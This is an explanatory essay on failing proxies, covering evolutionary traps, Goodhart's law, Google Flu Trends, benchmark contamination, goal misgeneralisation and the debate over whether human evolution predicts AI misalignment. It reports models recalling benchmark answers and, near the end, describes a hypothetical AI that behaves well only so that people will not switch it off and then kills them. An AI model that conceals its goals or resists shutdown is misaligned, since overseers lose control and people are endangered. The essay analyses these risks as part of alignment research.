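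Great tits in the Netherlands use spring temperature to time their egg-laying, and selection favours birds whose timing matches the peak in caterpillars. Phillip Gienapp and colleagues estimated that even mild climate change would move the best laying date at close to the fastest rate the birds could sustain. A second model, which allowed for plasticity, implied that faster warming would help the birds survive. Kopp and Matuszewski report that the researchers attributed this odd result to using mean spring temperature as a proxy for whatever determines the best date. The faster the warming, the less closely the proxy correlates with what it represents.

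### Faster learning also follows noise

Now suppose a bakery has a program that estimates demand for bread, which rises by one loaf a day. Each evening, the program moves its estimate a fraction s of the way towards that day's sales. This is a simple case of gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks. Gradient descent repeatedly changes a system's adjustable numbers in the direction that reduces its loss, a measure of its error.

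If the loss is quadratic, ½a(x − θ)², its slope at the estimate x is a(x − θ). A gradient step of size η changes the estimate to x − ηa(x − θ), which closes a fraction s = ηa of the gap. The estimate follows the same recursion as the flowering dates and trails demand by k/s. A neural network's loss is more complicated but often roughly quadratic near a minimum, with a different curvature a in each direction. The lag is largest in the directions with the least curvature, just as the plants lag further under weak selection.

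Setting s to 1 would cut the bakery's lag to a single loaf. However, sales also vary from day to day for reasons such as rain, and a program that jumps to the latest figure copies these accidents into its next estimate. Let σ² be the variance of this noise. Each update adds s² times σ² to the variance of the estimate and shrinks what remains from earlier days by a factor of (1 − s)². The two effects balance when the variance is sσ²/(2 − s), so the average squared error is

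(k/s)² + sσ²/(2 − s)

The first term is the squared lag, which falls as s rises, and the second is the effect of noise, which grows. If sales typically vary by 20 loaves, σ² is 400. With s = 0.05, the program trails demand by 20 loaves, and its typical error (the square root of the average squared error) is also about 20. With s = 0.8, the lag is just over one loaf, but noise brings the typical error to 16. With s = 0.2, the lag is 5 loaves and the typical error is about 8.

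When s is small, its best value is about (4k²/σ²)^(1/3), which gives 0.22 for the bakery, close to the exact answer of 0.20. If demand grew one-eighth as fast, the best s would be about a quarter as large. The formula requires k and σ², which a learner seldom knows in advance.

In *Adaptation in general temporally changing environments* (2020), populations face a similar trade-off, because more mutation lets them follow a moving optimum more closely but also produces more badly adapted offspring. The lag reduces mean fitness by c²/(2μ²), where c is the speed of the optimum and μ reflects the strength of mutation. Doubling μ cuts this loss to a quarter, but the mutations themselves then reduce fitness more.

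Random movement in the target has much the same effect as measurement noise. If the best flowering date varies randomly from one generation to the next around a fixed average, a population that responds to each change will usually have moved the wrong way for the next one, and would do better to stay near the average. Following the target helps when changes persist, for instance when one warm spring makes another more likely.

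### The price of an unpredictable target

The bakery could remove the lag given by this formula. Demand grows by the same amount every day, so a program that also estimated the trend could add it to each forecast. Selection can't look ahead because it responds only to present conditions. A forecasting program can't extrapolate either if the target changes without a pattern.

Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2013), in *Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization*, worked out how well any method can do when the changes are arbitrary but limited in total. In each of T rounds, a learner chooses an action X_t and incurs a loss f_t(X_t). Its regret is the difference between its expected total loss and that of an ideal rival who knows the best action x_t* in every round:

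Regret = Σ E[f_t(X_t)] − Σ f_t(x_t*)

The variation budget, V_T, limits how much the loss function can change over the whole period. To calculate the change between two rounds, one takes the action whose loss changes most, and the sum of these changes must not exceed V_T. For convex losses, which are bowl-shaped and have no false valleys, and noisy measurements of the slope, the lowest regret that any method can guarantee is of the order of

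V_T^(1/3) × T^(2/3)

If the loss function never changes, total regret grows like √T. Leaving out constant factors, a learner with a million rounds would have an average regret per round of 0.001 with a fixed loss, 0.01 with a budget of 1, and 0.1 with a budget of 1,000. For more sharply curved losses, such as the bakery's quadratic, total regret grows like √(V_T × T), compared with log T when the loss is fixed. If the budget grows in proportion to T, no method can guarantee that average regret will shrink towards zero, however long it runs.

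Besbes and colleagues reach the best possible rate with a simple procedure: take an algorithm designed for a fixed comparison, run it for a batch of Δ rounds, and then restart it. Long batches give the algorithm time to average out noise, and short ones stop it from relying on old information. Total regret is at most

(T/Δ) × G(Δ) + 2ΔV_T

with T/Δ rounded up, where G(Δ) is the algorithm's regret in one batch compared with the best single action for that batch. If G(Δ) grows like √Δ, the best batch length is of the order of (T/V_T)^(2/3). For a million rounds, that means about 10,000 rounds with a budget of 1 and 100 with a budget of 1,000.

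A learner's regret also depends on what it is compared with. Suppose the loss is x² for the first half of the rounds and x² − 2x for the second. The best action is 0 in the first half and 1 in the second. The best single action is ½, which is wrong in every round and gives a loss ¼ higher per round than switching would. A learner that always chose ½ would still have zero regret measured against the best single action.

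Later work extends these results. *Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization under L_{p,q}-Variation Measures* (Chen, Wang and Wang, 2017) gives less weight to changes that are brief or affect only a few actions. *Learning to Optimize under Non-Stationarity* (2018) covers linear bandits, in which the learner sees only the result of the option it chose and the average reward is a linear function of the option's features. The minimum regret there depends on the same powers of the budget and the number of rounds.

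All of these guarantees require feedback about the current target. If the bakery kept feeding its program last year's sales, the estimate would settle at last year's demand, and the gap between the estimate and current demand would then grow by a loaf a day for any value of s. A learner trained on a fixed proxy has the same problem when the true objective moves, which is one reason to update a reward model during training.

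### Networks that stop learning

Even with fresh feedback, s may not stay constant. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues found in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024) that neural networks can gradually lose the ability to learn. They made a long series of tasks from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In each task, a network learned to distinguish a new pair of categories, such as cats and houses.

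The tasks did not get harder on average, so worsening results meant that the networks were learning less well. On early tasks, they classified up to 88% of test images correctly. By the 2,000th task, they did little better than a linear network, a much simpler model, and some did worse. Researchers call this decline loss of plasticity. It differs from catastrophic forgetting, in which a network does badly on old tasks after learning new ones.

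In another experiment, researchers trained a simulated ant-like robot to walk while changing the friction of the floor every 2 million steps. They used proximal policy optimisation, a reinforcement-learning method also used to train language models. The robot did well until the first change and then got worse and worse. When the researchers kept the friction constant, performance still collapsed after about 3 million steps, and by 20 million the robot was failing every time. Even on a constant floor, the data the robot learned from changed as its behaviour changed.

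In the failing networks, many units had stopped responding to almost any input, and the remaining activity had become less varied. Some standard techniques, including the optimiser Adam, made the loss of learning ability worse. Penalising large weights (the strengths of a network's connections) often helped. Dohare and colleagues recommend continual backpropagation, which resets a small fraction of little-used units to random values during training. It kept the image classifiers learning, and with a slight penalty on large weights it largely kept the robot walking. The resets supply new variation much as mutation does in a population, although the algorithm picks the least useful units, whereas mutation is random.

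These networks were small compared with language models because the experiments required thousands of times more computation than training a single network. Dohare and colleagues could not run a comparable study on large language models, so their results don't show how quickly such models would lose plasticity. They noted that developers usually freeze a language model's weights before release and, when they have a lot of new data, often train a new network on the old and new data together. Training a new network avoids the damage that continual training can do, but it can cost millions of dollars each time, and the released model's weights don't adapt to changes that occur before the next one is trained.

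Researchers are still looking for the underlying cause. A 2025 workshop paper, *A unified noise-curvature view of loss of trainability*, relates the problem to noise in training and the curvature of the loss. *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2026) takes a theoretical approach to predicting the problem. A reliable prediction would help engineers decide when to reset part of a network and when to train a new one.

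## Why does a proxy that worked stop working when conditions change?

A proxy can stop working because the true objective has changed, as when a bakery keeps forecasting from last year's sales after demand has shifted. But it can also fail when the objective stays the same. A proxy is useful only while it correlates with the objective, and that correlation may depend on conditions that nobody had reason to notice.

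### Mayflies on asphalt

Mayflies grow up in water, and the adults have to find water again to lay their eggs. They look for horizontally polarised light, whose waves vibrate mostly from side to side. Water reflects light this way, and until recently little else in the landscape did. Asphalt roads, solar panels, glass buildings and even gravestones now reflect similar light, according to *Method to improve the survival of night-swarming mayflies near bridges*. Black cars do too, and *Unexpected Attraction of Polarotactic Water-Leaving Insects to Matt Black Car Surfaces* describes mayflies that laid batches of 6,000 to 9,000 eggs on car bodies, where the eggs soon dried out and died.

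In the summers of 2012 and 2013, researchers watched huge numbers of the mayfly *Ephoron virgo* lay their eggs on an asphalt bridge over the Danube. The females fly upstream along the river, but the bridge interrupts the polarised reflection from the water and its street lamps attract them. *Lamp-Lit Bridges as Dual Light-Traps for the Night-Swarming Mayfly, Ephoron virgo* describes both effects and cites an earlier count of 1.5 million mayflies on one lit road surface in a single night.

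Biologists call this an evolutionary trap, in which a response that once helped an animal now harms it because the environment has changed. The ecologists Martin Schlaepfer, Michael Runge and Paul Sherman described the general pattern in 2002.

Suppose that 100 hectares of a valley reflect strongly polarised light, and 99 of them are water. A mayfly that settles on any such surface finds water 99% of the time. If road builders then lay 99 hectares of asphalt, the same rule leads to water only about half the time (99 times in 199). *The influence of potential stressors on oviposition site selection* notes that roads and buildings can reflect polarised light more strongly than streams do, so the success rate could be even lower. If a hectare of asphalt attracts twice as many mayflies as a hectare of water, only about a third of them find water.

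The water still reflects polarised light as reliably as before. But the mayfly needs the converse to hold, that polarised light comes from water, and this depends on whether anything else in the valley reflects polarised light too. An entomologist who studied only ponds and streams would find nothing wrong with the cue.

A cue that is right half the time may still be the best one the insects have. If water covers 1% of the valley, a mayfly that landed at random would find it one time in a hundred. Selection can therefore keep favouring attraction to polarised light even as the population shrinks. A second cue that distinguished water from asphalt would help. Dragonflies and damselflies can assess other features of water, but *Attraction to water and polarization in dragonflies and damselflies* reports that it is still unclear how important these features are relative to polarisation.

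Other traps involve timing or false alarms. Lake sturgeon use water temperature and the lunar cycle to decide when to spawn, and the climate is making these cues less reliable. *Mismatch in Chronology of Environmental Cues That Initiate Spawning Increases Predation Risk* reports that spawning dates have shifted over several decades. In experiments with predators, fewer larvae survived under the conditions associated with these shifts. *Ecological and evolutionary factors of intraspecific variation in inducible defenses* explains that pesticides can trigger the anti-predator defences of the water flea *Daphnia* when no predator is near.

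Animals can create a trap by adapting. Mortier and Bonte (2020), in *Trapped by habitat choice*, kept spider mites for ten generations under three kinds of selection on their choice of host plant. The mites preferred cucumber to tomato at the start and still did at the end. By then cucumber had become the worse choice, because the mites had changed in how well they lived on the same plants.

### Goodhart's law

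The best-known statement about failing proxies comes from monetary policy. The economist Charles Goodhart joined the Bank of England in 1968, when economists were arguing about whether the demand for money was predictable. If a central bank knew how much money people would hold at given incomes and interest rates, it could use the money supply as a guide to future inflation and control that supply through interest rates. In *Whither Now?*, Goodhart (1997) recalls that he and his colleagues found quite a stable relationship between money demand, incomes and interest rates in British data, both for narrow money (M1) and for a broader measure that included interest-bearing deposits (£M3). A later Bank study concluded that equations describing this relationship were accurate enough "to be a useful guide for monetary policy". Hacche's *The demand for money in the United Kingdom* quotes this judgement,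 then re-examines it using newer data.

In 1971 the Bank of England lifted its direct controls on lending, partly because of Goodhart's work. Banks began competing for large deposits by offering higher interest rates. At times, the rates were so high that some borrowers could arguably profit by depositing borrowed money. Broad money grew far faster in 1972 and 1973 than incomes and interest rates could explain. The equation for it failed within a couple of years, though the one for M1 continued to work.

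Goodhart noticed that similar equations were failing in most developed countries, and that the worst failure almost always involved the measure the central bank had chosen to watch. At a conference in Sydney in 1975, he joked in a footnote that a pattern found in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". This became known as Goodhart's law.

Critics at the time blamed the British breakdown on loose monetary policy, but Goodhart attributes much of it to the new rules for banks. The M1 equation survived, which supports him because the banks were competing mainly for interest-bearing deposits. *On Some Recent Developments in Monetary Economics*, a Reserve Bank of Australia paper, cites some later evidence for the general pattern. In a 1985 comparison of developed economies, the measure each country targeted behaved differently from the measures it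 did not target.

In what is now called the Lucas critique, the American economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that relationships in economic data reflect people's decisions under the policy of the time, so they may not hold when the policy changes. Suppose a shop sells 100 jars of coffee in a normal week. It halves the price for one week, without warning, and sells 400. The manager concludes that halving the price quadruples sales and makes the discount permanent. The sales data are accurate, but many of the extra jars went into cupboards because customers expected the old price to return. With a permanent discount they have no reason to stock up, and sales settle at perhaps 130 a week.

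*Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account reposted on a central-banking blog, calls the law a "humorous, throwaway line" that still contains the core of Lucas's argument. It adds that the authorities may overlook manipulation because they too want to report that they have met the target.

### Which failures need a change of conditions?

People now apply Goodhart's law to almost any proxy that fails. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four mechanisms of failure, only some of which require conditions to change.

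The regressional variant of Goodhart's law occurs even when conditions stay the same, in the very population where the proxy was found to correlate with the goal. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Height correlates imperfectly with ability, so the tallest candidates are usually less exceptional in ability than in height. If a score M equals the true value G plus independent noise, and both G and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance, candidates who score 10 points above average are, on average, only 5 points above average in true value.

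In the extremal variant, selection picks out cases unlike those in which people first observed the correlation, so the proxy can fail even if the outside world hasn't changed. Suppose a wind gauge reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. Someone who looks only at the highest readings will find far more damage than they would expect from the ordinary readings, even though neither the gauge nor the weather has changed.

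In the causal variant, the person using the proxy causes the change. A company that builds many windmills where its model predicts strong winds may slow the wind enough to invalidate the model. Similarly, a teacher who raises pupils' marks by altering them breaks the link between marks and learning.

In the adversarial variant, the proxy fails because other people pursue their own aims. British officials in colonial India supposedly offered a reward for dead cobras, so people bred cobras and killed them to collect it. The Bank of England's experience combines the causal and adversarial variants, since the Bank changed the rules and the commercial banks then pursued market share under the new rules.

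The mayfly case does not fit any of Manheim and Garrabrant's four types of Goodhart effect, because they define a Goodhart effect as one in which optimisation causes the correlation to collapse. Roads broke the correlation for mayflies, but nobody built them to exploit mayflies or because of anything the mayflies did. This distinction affects how a proxy can be repaired. Reducing optimisation can help if selection has gone too far, but a mayfly that searched less eagerly for polarised light would still land on asphalt half the time.

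### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends used web searches to estimate what share of visits to American doctors were for flu-like illness. Its developers built it to predict the official figures from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which usually arrive about two weeks late. In February 2013 the journal *Nature* reported that Flu Trends' estimates were more than double the CDC's. In *The Parable of Google Flu* (2014), David Lazer and three colleagues investigated the error.

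The system's estimates were wrong well before the errors made headlines. They were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011, and they exceeded the actual level by more than 50% in the 2011–12 season. The following winter, they overshot the peak by 130%, according to Lazer.

Part of the design was unsound from the start. The developers searched through 50 million search terms for those that best matched 1,152 data points. With so many candidates, some terms will match by accident, or because they also peak in winter. The developers removed searches about high-school basketball for this reason but could not recognise every such term. Lazer and colleagues call the first version "part flu detector, part winter detector", and it missed the 2009 swine flu pandemic, which spread outside the usual season.

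Google updated the model in 2009, but it also kept changing the search engine that supplied the model's data. In June 2011 it reported that it had begun suggesting additional searches, and in February 2012 that it was offering possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as "fever" and "cough". Suppose that 1,000 people with flu used to make 2,000 relevant searches, and that the suggestions raise this to 3,000. A program that still assumes two searches per patient will estimate 1,500 patients. The searches are genuine and nobody is trying to fool the program, but each search now corresponds to fewer patients.

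The evidence for this second cause is circumstantial. Google never published the 45 search terms in the model, so Lazer and colleagues used another Google service to find terms that tracked the CDC's data. Searches for flu treatments, and for how to tell flu from a cold, closely tracked the model's errors. A rival explanation was that alarming news coverage had led healthy people to search for information about flu. This may have contributed in the winter of 2012–13, but it can't easily account for two years of overestimates, and the same model had withstood earlier media panics about flu.

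Regular correction would have removed much of the error, whatever its cause. A simple forecast from earlier CDC figures had an average error more than a third lower than that of Google Flu Trends. Combining the two and adjusting for recent errors cut the average error to less than half that of Google Flu Trends alone. The search data was still useful, but someone had to keep checking how much flu a given number of searches represented.

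### SWE-bench Verified

Software developers often use standard problem sets, called benchmarks, to compare AI models. OpenAI released one called SWE-bench Verified in August 2024. Each of its 500 problems comes from a real bug report in one of 12 open-source projects. A model receives the report and the faulty code and must write a fix that passes tests it can't see. The benchmark became a standard measure of coding ability, but OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026 and gave its reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

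One reason was that many of the tests had been wrong from the start. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that an OpenAI model, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). In about a third of the 138, the tests rejected correct repairs because they demanded particular details. One test required a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem never mentioned. In about another fifth, the tests checked for features that the problem had not mentioned. These flaws remained even though three experts had vetted every problem before the benchmark's release.

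The other reason was that some of the answers were in the models' training data. The bug reports and their repairs are public, and developers train models on public code. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three other models (from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google) for up to 15 turns per problem to find out what they had memorised. All three could reproduce the original repair or specific wording from the problem in some cases. A model's score is a good proxy for its skill only if it hasn't been trained on the problems. OpenAI also found that models were more likely to solve problems they had been trained on, but it gave no estimate of how much this raised their scores.

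The faulty tests and the leaked answers made each other worse. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the problem didn't specify. The model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the release notes of a later version of the software. A skilled programmer who hadn't seen those notes would probably have failed the tests.

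The tests' flaws, which were just as bad in 2024, also mattered more as models improved. A model that solves 150 of the 500 problems fails 350, so the 82 faulty problems can explain less than a quarter of its failures. The best models had reached 80.9%, which means they failed about 95 problems, and the faulty ones could account for most of those failures.

Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed". OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, where it had found less evidence of memorised answers. In a later audit, however, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken too. New problems can avoid leaked answers for a time, but they still need sound tests.

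### A correct reward and the wrong goal

A system trained on a correct score can still learn a bad proxy, because it may learn to pursue something that merely coincided with the score during training. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* with CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin earned 10 points and nothing else scored, so the score rewarded exactly what the researchers wanted.

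In every training level, the coin lay at the right-hand end, next to a wall. "Get the coin" and "go right" therefore earned the same reward, so training did not favour one over the other. The researchers then put the coin in random reachable places. The trained agent still dodged the enemies skilfully, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. It didn't ignore coins entirely, since it picked up more than it would have if they had been invisible.

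The levels varied in many ways other than the coin's position, but this did not help. In a later repetition, *CoinRun* (2023), the researchers trained a standard agent on 100,000 computer-generated levels for 200 million time steps. Varied obstacles teach an agent to handle new ones, but as long as the coin stays in the same place, the agent never loses reward by going right.

Langosco and colleagues call the failure goal misgeneralisation, and distinguish it from a failure of capability, in which the agent dies or gets stuck. Their formal definition compares two probabilities for the route τ that an agent takes in the new environment. One, p_agt(τ), is the probability of that route if the agent is pursuing some reward, averaged over many possible rewards. The other, p_dev(τ), is its probability if the agent is following some rule without a goal. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the agent's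 true reward is low and, on average,

p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ)

Running straight to the wrong end of a level meets this definition, whereas wandering aimlessly would not.

Agents made similar mistakes in other games. One learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, excluding those where the red line blocked its way. Both choices were consistent with its training, because the reward alone did not determine whether colour or shape mattered. Another agent earned points for opening chests and trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. When the researchers reversed the proportions, it often collected every key before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless.

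*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) contrasts goal misgeneralisation with goal misspecification, in which the training objective itself fails to capture what people want. Rewarding an agent for capturing pieces in chess would be a misspecification. The two can occur together, and an engineer who sees only the bad behaviour may not know which to fix. In CoinRun, an engineer who checked the reward function would have found nothing wrong with it.

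### Moving the coin during training

A small amount of the right variety in training can greatly reduce an agent's reliance on a proxy. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent became much better at pursuing it. Suppose that going right misses the coin in half of those levels. That strategy then earns an average of 9.9 points per level instead of 10, and over millions of attempts even this small difference can favour going for the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a replication, scattered the coins over only the rightmost 20% of each level, and the agent then coped with coins anywhere. The maze games required more variety. An agent that had learned to find cheese in the top right-hand corner kept relying on that location until the cheese appeared across quite a large region.

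Designers may not know which correlation to break, or may include too few cases that break it. If only one level in 1,000 has a coin elsewhere, "go right" loses an average of 0.005 points per level, which an imperfect training process could easily fail to correct. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes judging an agent by its worst regret instead of its average score. Worst regret is the agent's largest expected shortfall from the best achievable score. "Go right" has a regret of 5 points on levels with a moved coin, however rare they are. The paper proves that goal misgeneralisation is possible when training approximately maximises the average score, but not when it approximately minimises the worst regret.

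The experiments were less conclusive than the proof. In simple computer-generated grid worlds, agents trained on randomly drawn levels learned the wrong goal. Methods that search for levels where the agent has high regret were more robust, but they didn't always find the policy required by the theory.

Another approach adds a check while the agent is acting. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies agents that propose their own targets and then estimate whether they can reach them. It argues that better estimates reduce goal misgeneralisation because the agent can reject problematic targets. Checking whether a target is reachable would not have been enough in CoinRun, since the agent could easily reach the right-hand end.

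Minimax regret also depends on the levels the training program can produce. If the program always puts the coin at the right-hand end, "go right" has no regret on any level, and the method can't distinguish it from the intended goal.

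## Do the changing targets of natural selection weaken the argument from evolution to AI?

The CoinRun agent trained on one criterion and learned to pursue something else. People who fear advanced AI often cite a much larger example of the same failure, the human species. Their argument has three steps:

1. Natural selection optimised humans for inclusive genetic fitness.
2. Humans do not try to maximise their inclusive genetic fitness. Many use contraception, for instance.
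3. So an AI that developers train to pursue some goal may not pursue it, especially once its abilities or surroundings change.

However, natural selection has no written objective, and the traits it favours keep changing, whereas developers can apply the same criterion throughout training. Some critics conclude that the first step of the argument is wrong, and one thinks the history of evolution is, if anything, a reason for optimism about AI.

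### How the argument developed

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI risk, set out the biological half of the argument in *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers* (2007). He argued that an organism acts on the adaptations that helped its ancestors and does not work out what would spread its genes now. Fifty thousand years ago, a taste for sugar and fat led people to scarce and valuable food. Human taste buds have not changed, but calories in rich countries are now plentiful enough to do harm. Ice cream contains more sugar, fat and salt than anything our ancestors could find.

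In *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), Evan Hubinger and colleagues supplied much of the vocabulary for the AI half of the argument. They defined an optimiser as a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective explicitly represented within the system. Training may produce a system that is itself an optimiser, which they called a mesa-optimiser, and its objective may differ from the training objective. They gave evolution and the human brain as an example.

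Yudkowsky drew a bleaker lesson in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect disaster. He argued that even intensive training on an exact, simple loss function does not make an AI adopt that function as its goal. Humans kept reproducing after they invented farming, he wrote, but much later a burst of technology, including contraception, invalidated many of the assumptions behind their evolved behaviour at once.

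His colleague Nate Soares predicted a "sharp left turn", a point at which an AI's abilities suddenly extend to many new tasks but its good behaviour does not. *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* quotes the 2022 essay where he argued for this. Early humans ate because they were hungry and had sex because it felt good, and they could not have reasoned about genetic fitness. When their descendants became able to, they still did not eat or have sex for the sake of their genes, and they invented condoms.

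In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022), Soares asks readers whether they would agree to die now if their atoms were then used to build something that spread their genes as widely as possible. Anyone who cared only about genetic fitness should find the offer almost unbeatable. Soares doesn't want it, and he expects that few readers will.

Yudkowsky and Soares made the comparison central to their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in a chapter called "You Don't Get What You Train For". On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares explained that a liking for sweet and fatty food once led people to eat healthily. The small difference between what they liked and what was good for them grew large, he said, when technology produced Oreos and Doritos. The book's conclusion is much stronger than "may not pursue it". Yudkowsky and Soares call a mature AI's preferences "vanishingly unlikely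 to be aligned with our own", however people train it, in a passage quoted in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a critical essay by Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025).

### Sotala's moth breeder

The researcher Kaj Sotala rejects the first step. He argues that fitness measures how strongly selection favours a trait, and that treating this measure as the target is a mistake.

His example is a breeder of peppered moths who likes light ones. Of 100 moths, 36 have two copies of a "light" allele, 48 have one copy and 16 have none. The breeder mates all the moths with two copies, three-quarters of those with one, and half of those with none. If each parent contributes 100 sperm or eggs, each light allele leaves 45 copies on average and each dark allele leaves 32.5. These numbers are the alleles' fitnesses, and they measure how strongly the breeder favours lightness. But it would be odd to say that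 the breeder is optimising the moths for fitness, since any trait the breeder chose would have the higher fitness.

Sotala points out that the equations stay the same if birds do the selecting. He concludes that natural selection optimised moths for a colour that suited their woods, and humans for many particular traits. As climates changed and rivals adapted, selection favoured different traits, sometimes the opposite of what it had favoured before. He therefore sees no reason to expect the human mind to pursue fitness. On his view, we should expect it to pursue what selection favoured pursuing, such as sex, children and their safety, and he thinks it mostly does.

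An image classifier is different because its trainers reward correct answers throughout training. Sotala compares training an AI to care about human values with evolution selecting humans to care about their offspring, a trait that has lasted well. Humans sometimes neglect their children for other things they evolved to want, but an AI trained only to care about people would have fewer competing goals. He warns against relying much on analogies, but takes this one as weak evidence that an AI's goals might survive an increase in its abilities better than ours did.

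The AI researcher Leo Gao accepts most of Sotala's biology but not the comparison between birds and breeders. A breeder chooses a colour and then breeds moths of that colour. In the wild, selection changed direction when the soot cleared, but a breeder who likes dark moths would have kept breeding them. So survival and reproduction, rather than any single colour, explain the wild moths' whole history.

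Gao's reply shows that Sotala's objection changes at most the wording of the argument's first step. One can say that selection favoured whatever spread genes in each generation without claiming that it optimised a fixed function. The rest of the argument still works, because people today know roughly what would spread their genes and mostly do other things.

### Contraception and family size

Sotala also disputes the usual story about contraception, in which people had children because they wanted sex, until technology separated the two. Sex alone never produced many descendants, because children die without years of care. He cites a 2022 study in which 78% of respondents had or wanted children.

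People also limited their families long before modern contraception. Sotala takes his evidence from *The Anthropology of Childhood*, a survey of child-rearing across cultures. The Ache, a foraging people in Paraguay, killed about one child in five, because small children were a heavy burden on parents who were always on the move. One field study of the Ayoreo of Bolivia found that 54 of 141 births ended in infanticide. The Tapirapé of Brazil allowed three children per family. Farmers, whose children soon start to work, have larger families than foragers. Sotala thinks people evolved to weigh children against other wants according to circumstances. He also mentions the economist Robin Hanson's suggestion that wealth is returning modern societies to the habits of foragers.

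This evidence counts against the idea that our ancestors had as many children as they could. It is weaker evidence that today's small families follow the same rule, because having fewer births can increase fitness. Suppose a forager who has six children can keep only two alive, while one who spaces out four births raises three. The forager with fewer births then leaves more descendants. A prosperous couple who could raise four children but choose to have one do not gain descendants this way.

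One reader of Sotala's essay objected that infanticide is a terrible substitute for contraception, because the mother has already gone through the dangers and physical strain of pregnancy. That would explain why the arrival of contraception affects birth rates so much. Sotala replied that he had never meant the two were equivalent.

The same reader asked why so few men donate to sperm banks, where some donors father hundreds of children with little effort. Sotala replied that our ancestors had no sperm banks, so selection never favoured a desire to donate. This is surely right, but it supports the second step of the argument, because a mind can know what the criterion rewards without wanting it. A man can understand exactly how donating would multiply his descendants and still not want to do it.

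*Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* judges the outcome by how many copies of human genes exist, not by human motives. Intelligence has enormously increased that number, and we know of no species that became clever, stopped reproducing and died out. On this view, evolution produced a mind that does very well by evolution's criterion. However, effective contraception has been widely available for only a few generations, and Sotala acknowledges that many populations now have too few births to replace themselves. It is too early to tell how this will affect human numbers in the long run.

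Selection also continues, so if conditions stayed the same for long enough, people with a strong desire for children would leave more descendants, and the desire would spread. Natural selection can correct its failures in this way because a childless couple can't prevent other people from having children. Developers can correct an AI's goals by further training, but only if they notice the problem and the AI can't yet stop them.

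### Does the argument need a fixed target?

Gao's main reply to Sotala is that a changing target doesn't matter. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, learned partly by playing versions of itself. Early in training, a simple tactic may win because the opponents are weak. Once they learn to defend against it, the tactic stops earning reward. Such changes are common in reinforcement learning with several agents, and Gao sees no important difference between them and the changes in natural selection.

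Sotala responded that AlphaGo always earns its reward for winning. The bacteria gain from making a toxin in one period and from not making it in the next, which he compared to rewarding a Go program for winning, then for losing, then for winning again. But this comparison treats making the toxin, a trait that selection sometimes favours, as if it were the criterion for selection.

His argument was stronger when he described how the criterion reaches the learner. AlphaGo's training connects every game to its result, so it shapes the program directly towards winning positions. Humans evolved a mixture of wants rather than the single aim of having surviving offspring. Some of these wants are closely tied to reproduction and others, such as the wish to make great art, only loosely. But this difference would remain even if the environment had never changed. Hunger and affection could still have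 served in place of an explicit desire to spread one's genes, which our distant ancestors couldn't have understood anyway.

Changing conditions may even favour systems that pursue the criterion itself. If one behaviour is always best, selection or training can just produce that behaviour. When the best behaviour varies, a system does better if it can work out what will succeed, which is why the CoinRun agents became better at pursuing the coin once it moved around. So a developer has reason to keep the criterion constant but vary the conditions.

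Sotala eventually separated two versions of the argument. The weak version is that a behaviour or goal persists after its consequences have changed, so we have no particular reason to expect a trained AI to do what its developers intended in very different circumstances. Sotala accepts this. The strong version is that human history gives us good reason to expect an AI's behaviour to depart unrecognisably far from the intended goal. He rejects this because human behaviour has not changed that much.

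Gao replied that he needs only the weak version. Some drives, such as those to breathe or blink, closely specify an action. Others, such as curiosity, altruism and the fear of death, leave a person to work out what to do, so they can suddenly lead to very different actions when circumstances change. For most of history, nobody tried to eradicate a disease. Then, without needing a new drive, people who understood microbes manufactured vaccines on a large scale, set up international organisations and eliminated smallpox.

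Sotala thinks people of the distant past would have understood this perfectly well. They hated disease too, and might have celebrated the doctors as heroes. We can still follow the motives of characters in Homer. A tribal warrior might despise office life, but Sotala suspects he could come to like our society if he found that it offered him respect in other ways. If an AI's goals changed only as much as human goals have, Sotala argues, we would generally be happy with the result.

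Sotala and Gao measure the change differently. Sotala asks whether earlier humans would recognise our motives, while Gao asks whether the old motives still have the effects that made selection favour them. Someone who trains an AI to run a hospital cares mainly about effects. If circumstances change and the AI's behaviour then leads to fewer recoveries, the fact that its motives are easy to understand does little to make up for that.

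Gao's most alarming example, however, goes beyond anything in human evolution. He imagines an AI that has wanted to make tiny metal squiggles all along and keeps people happy only so that they won't switch it off. Once they no longer can, it kills them and makes squiggles. The AI's drive stays the same throughout, as in his other examples. But no early human behaved well to deceive natural selection, so evidence for such concealment has to come from elsewhere.

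### Evolution as an optimiser

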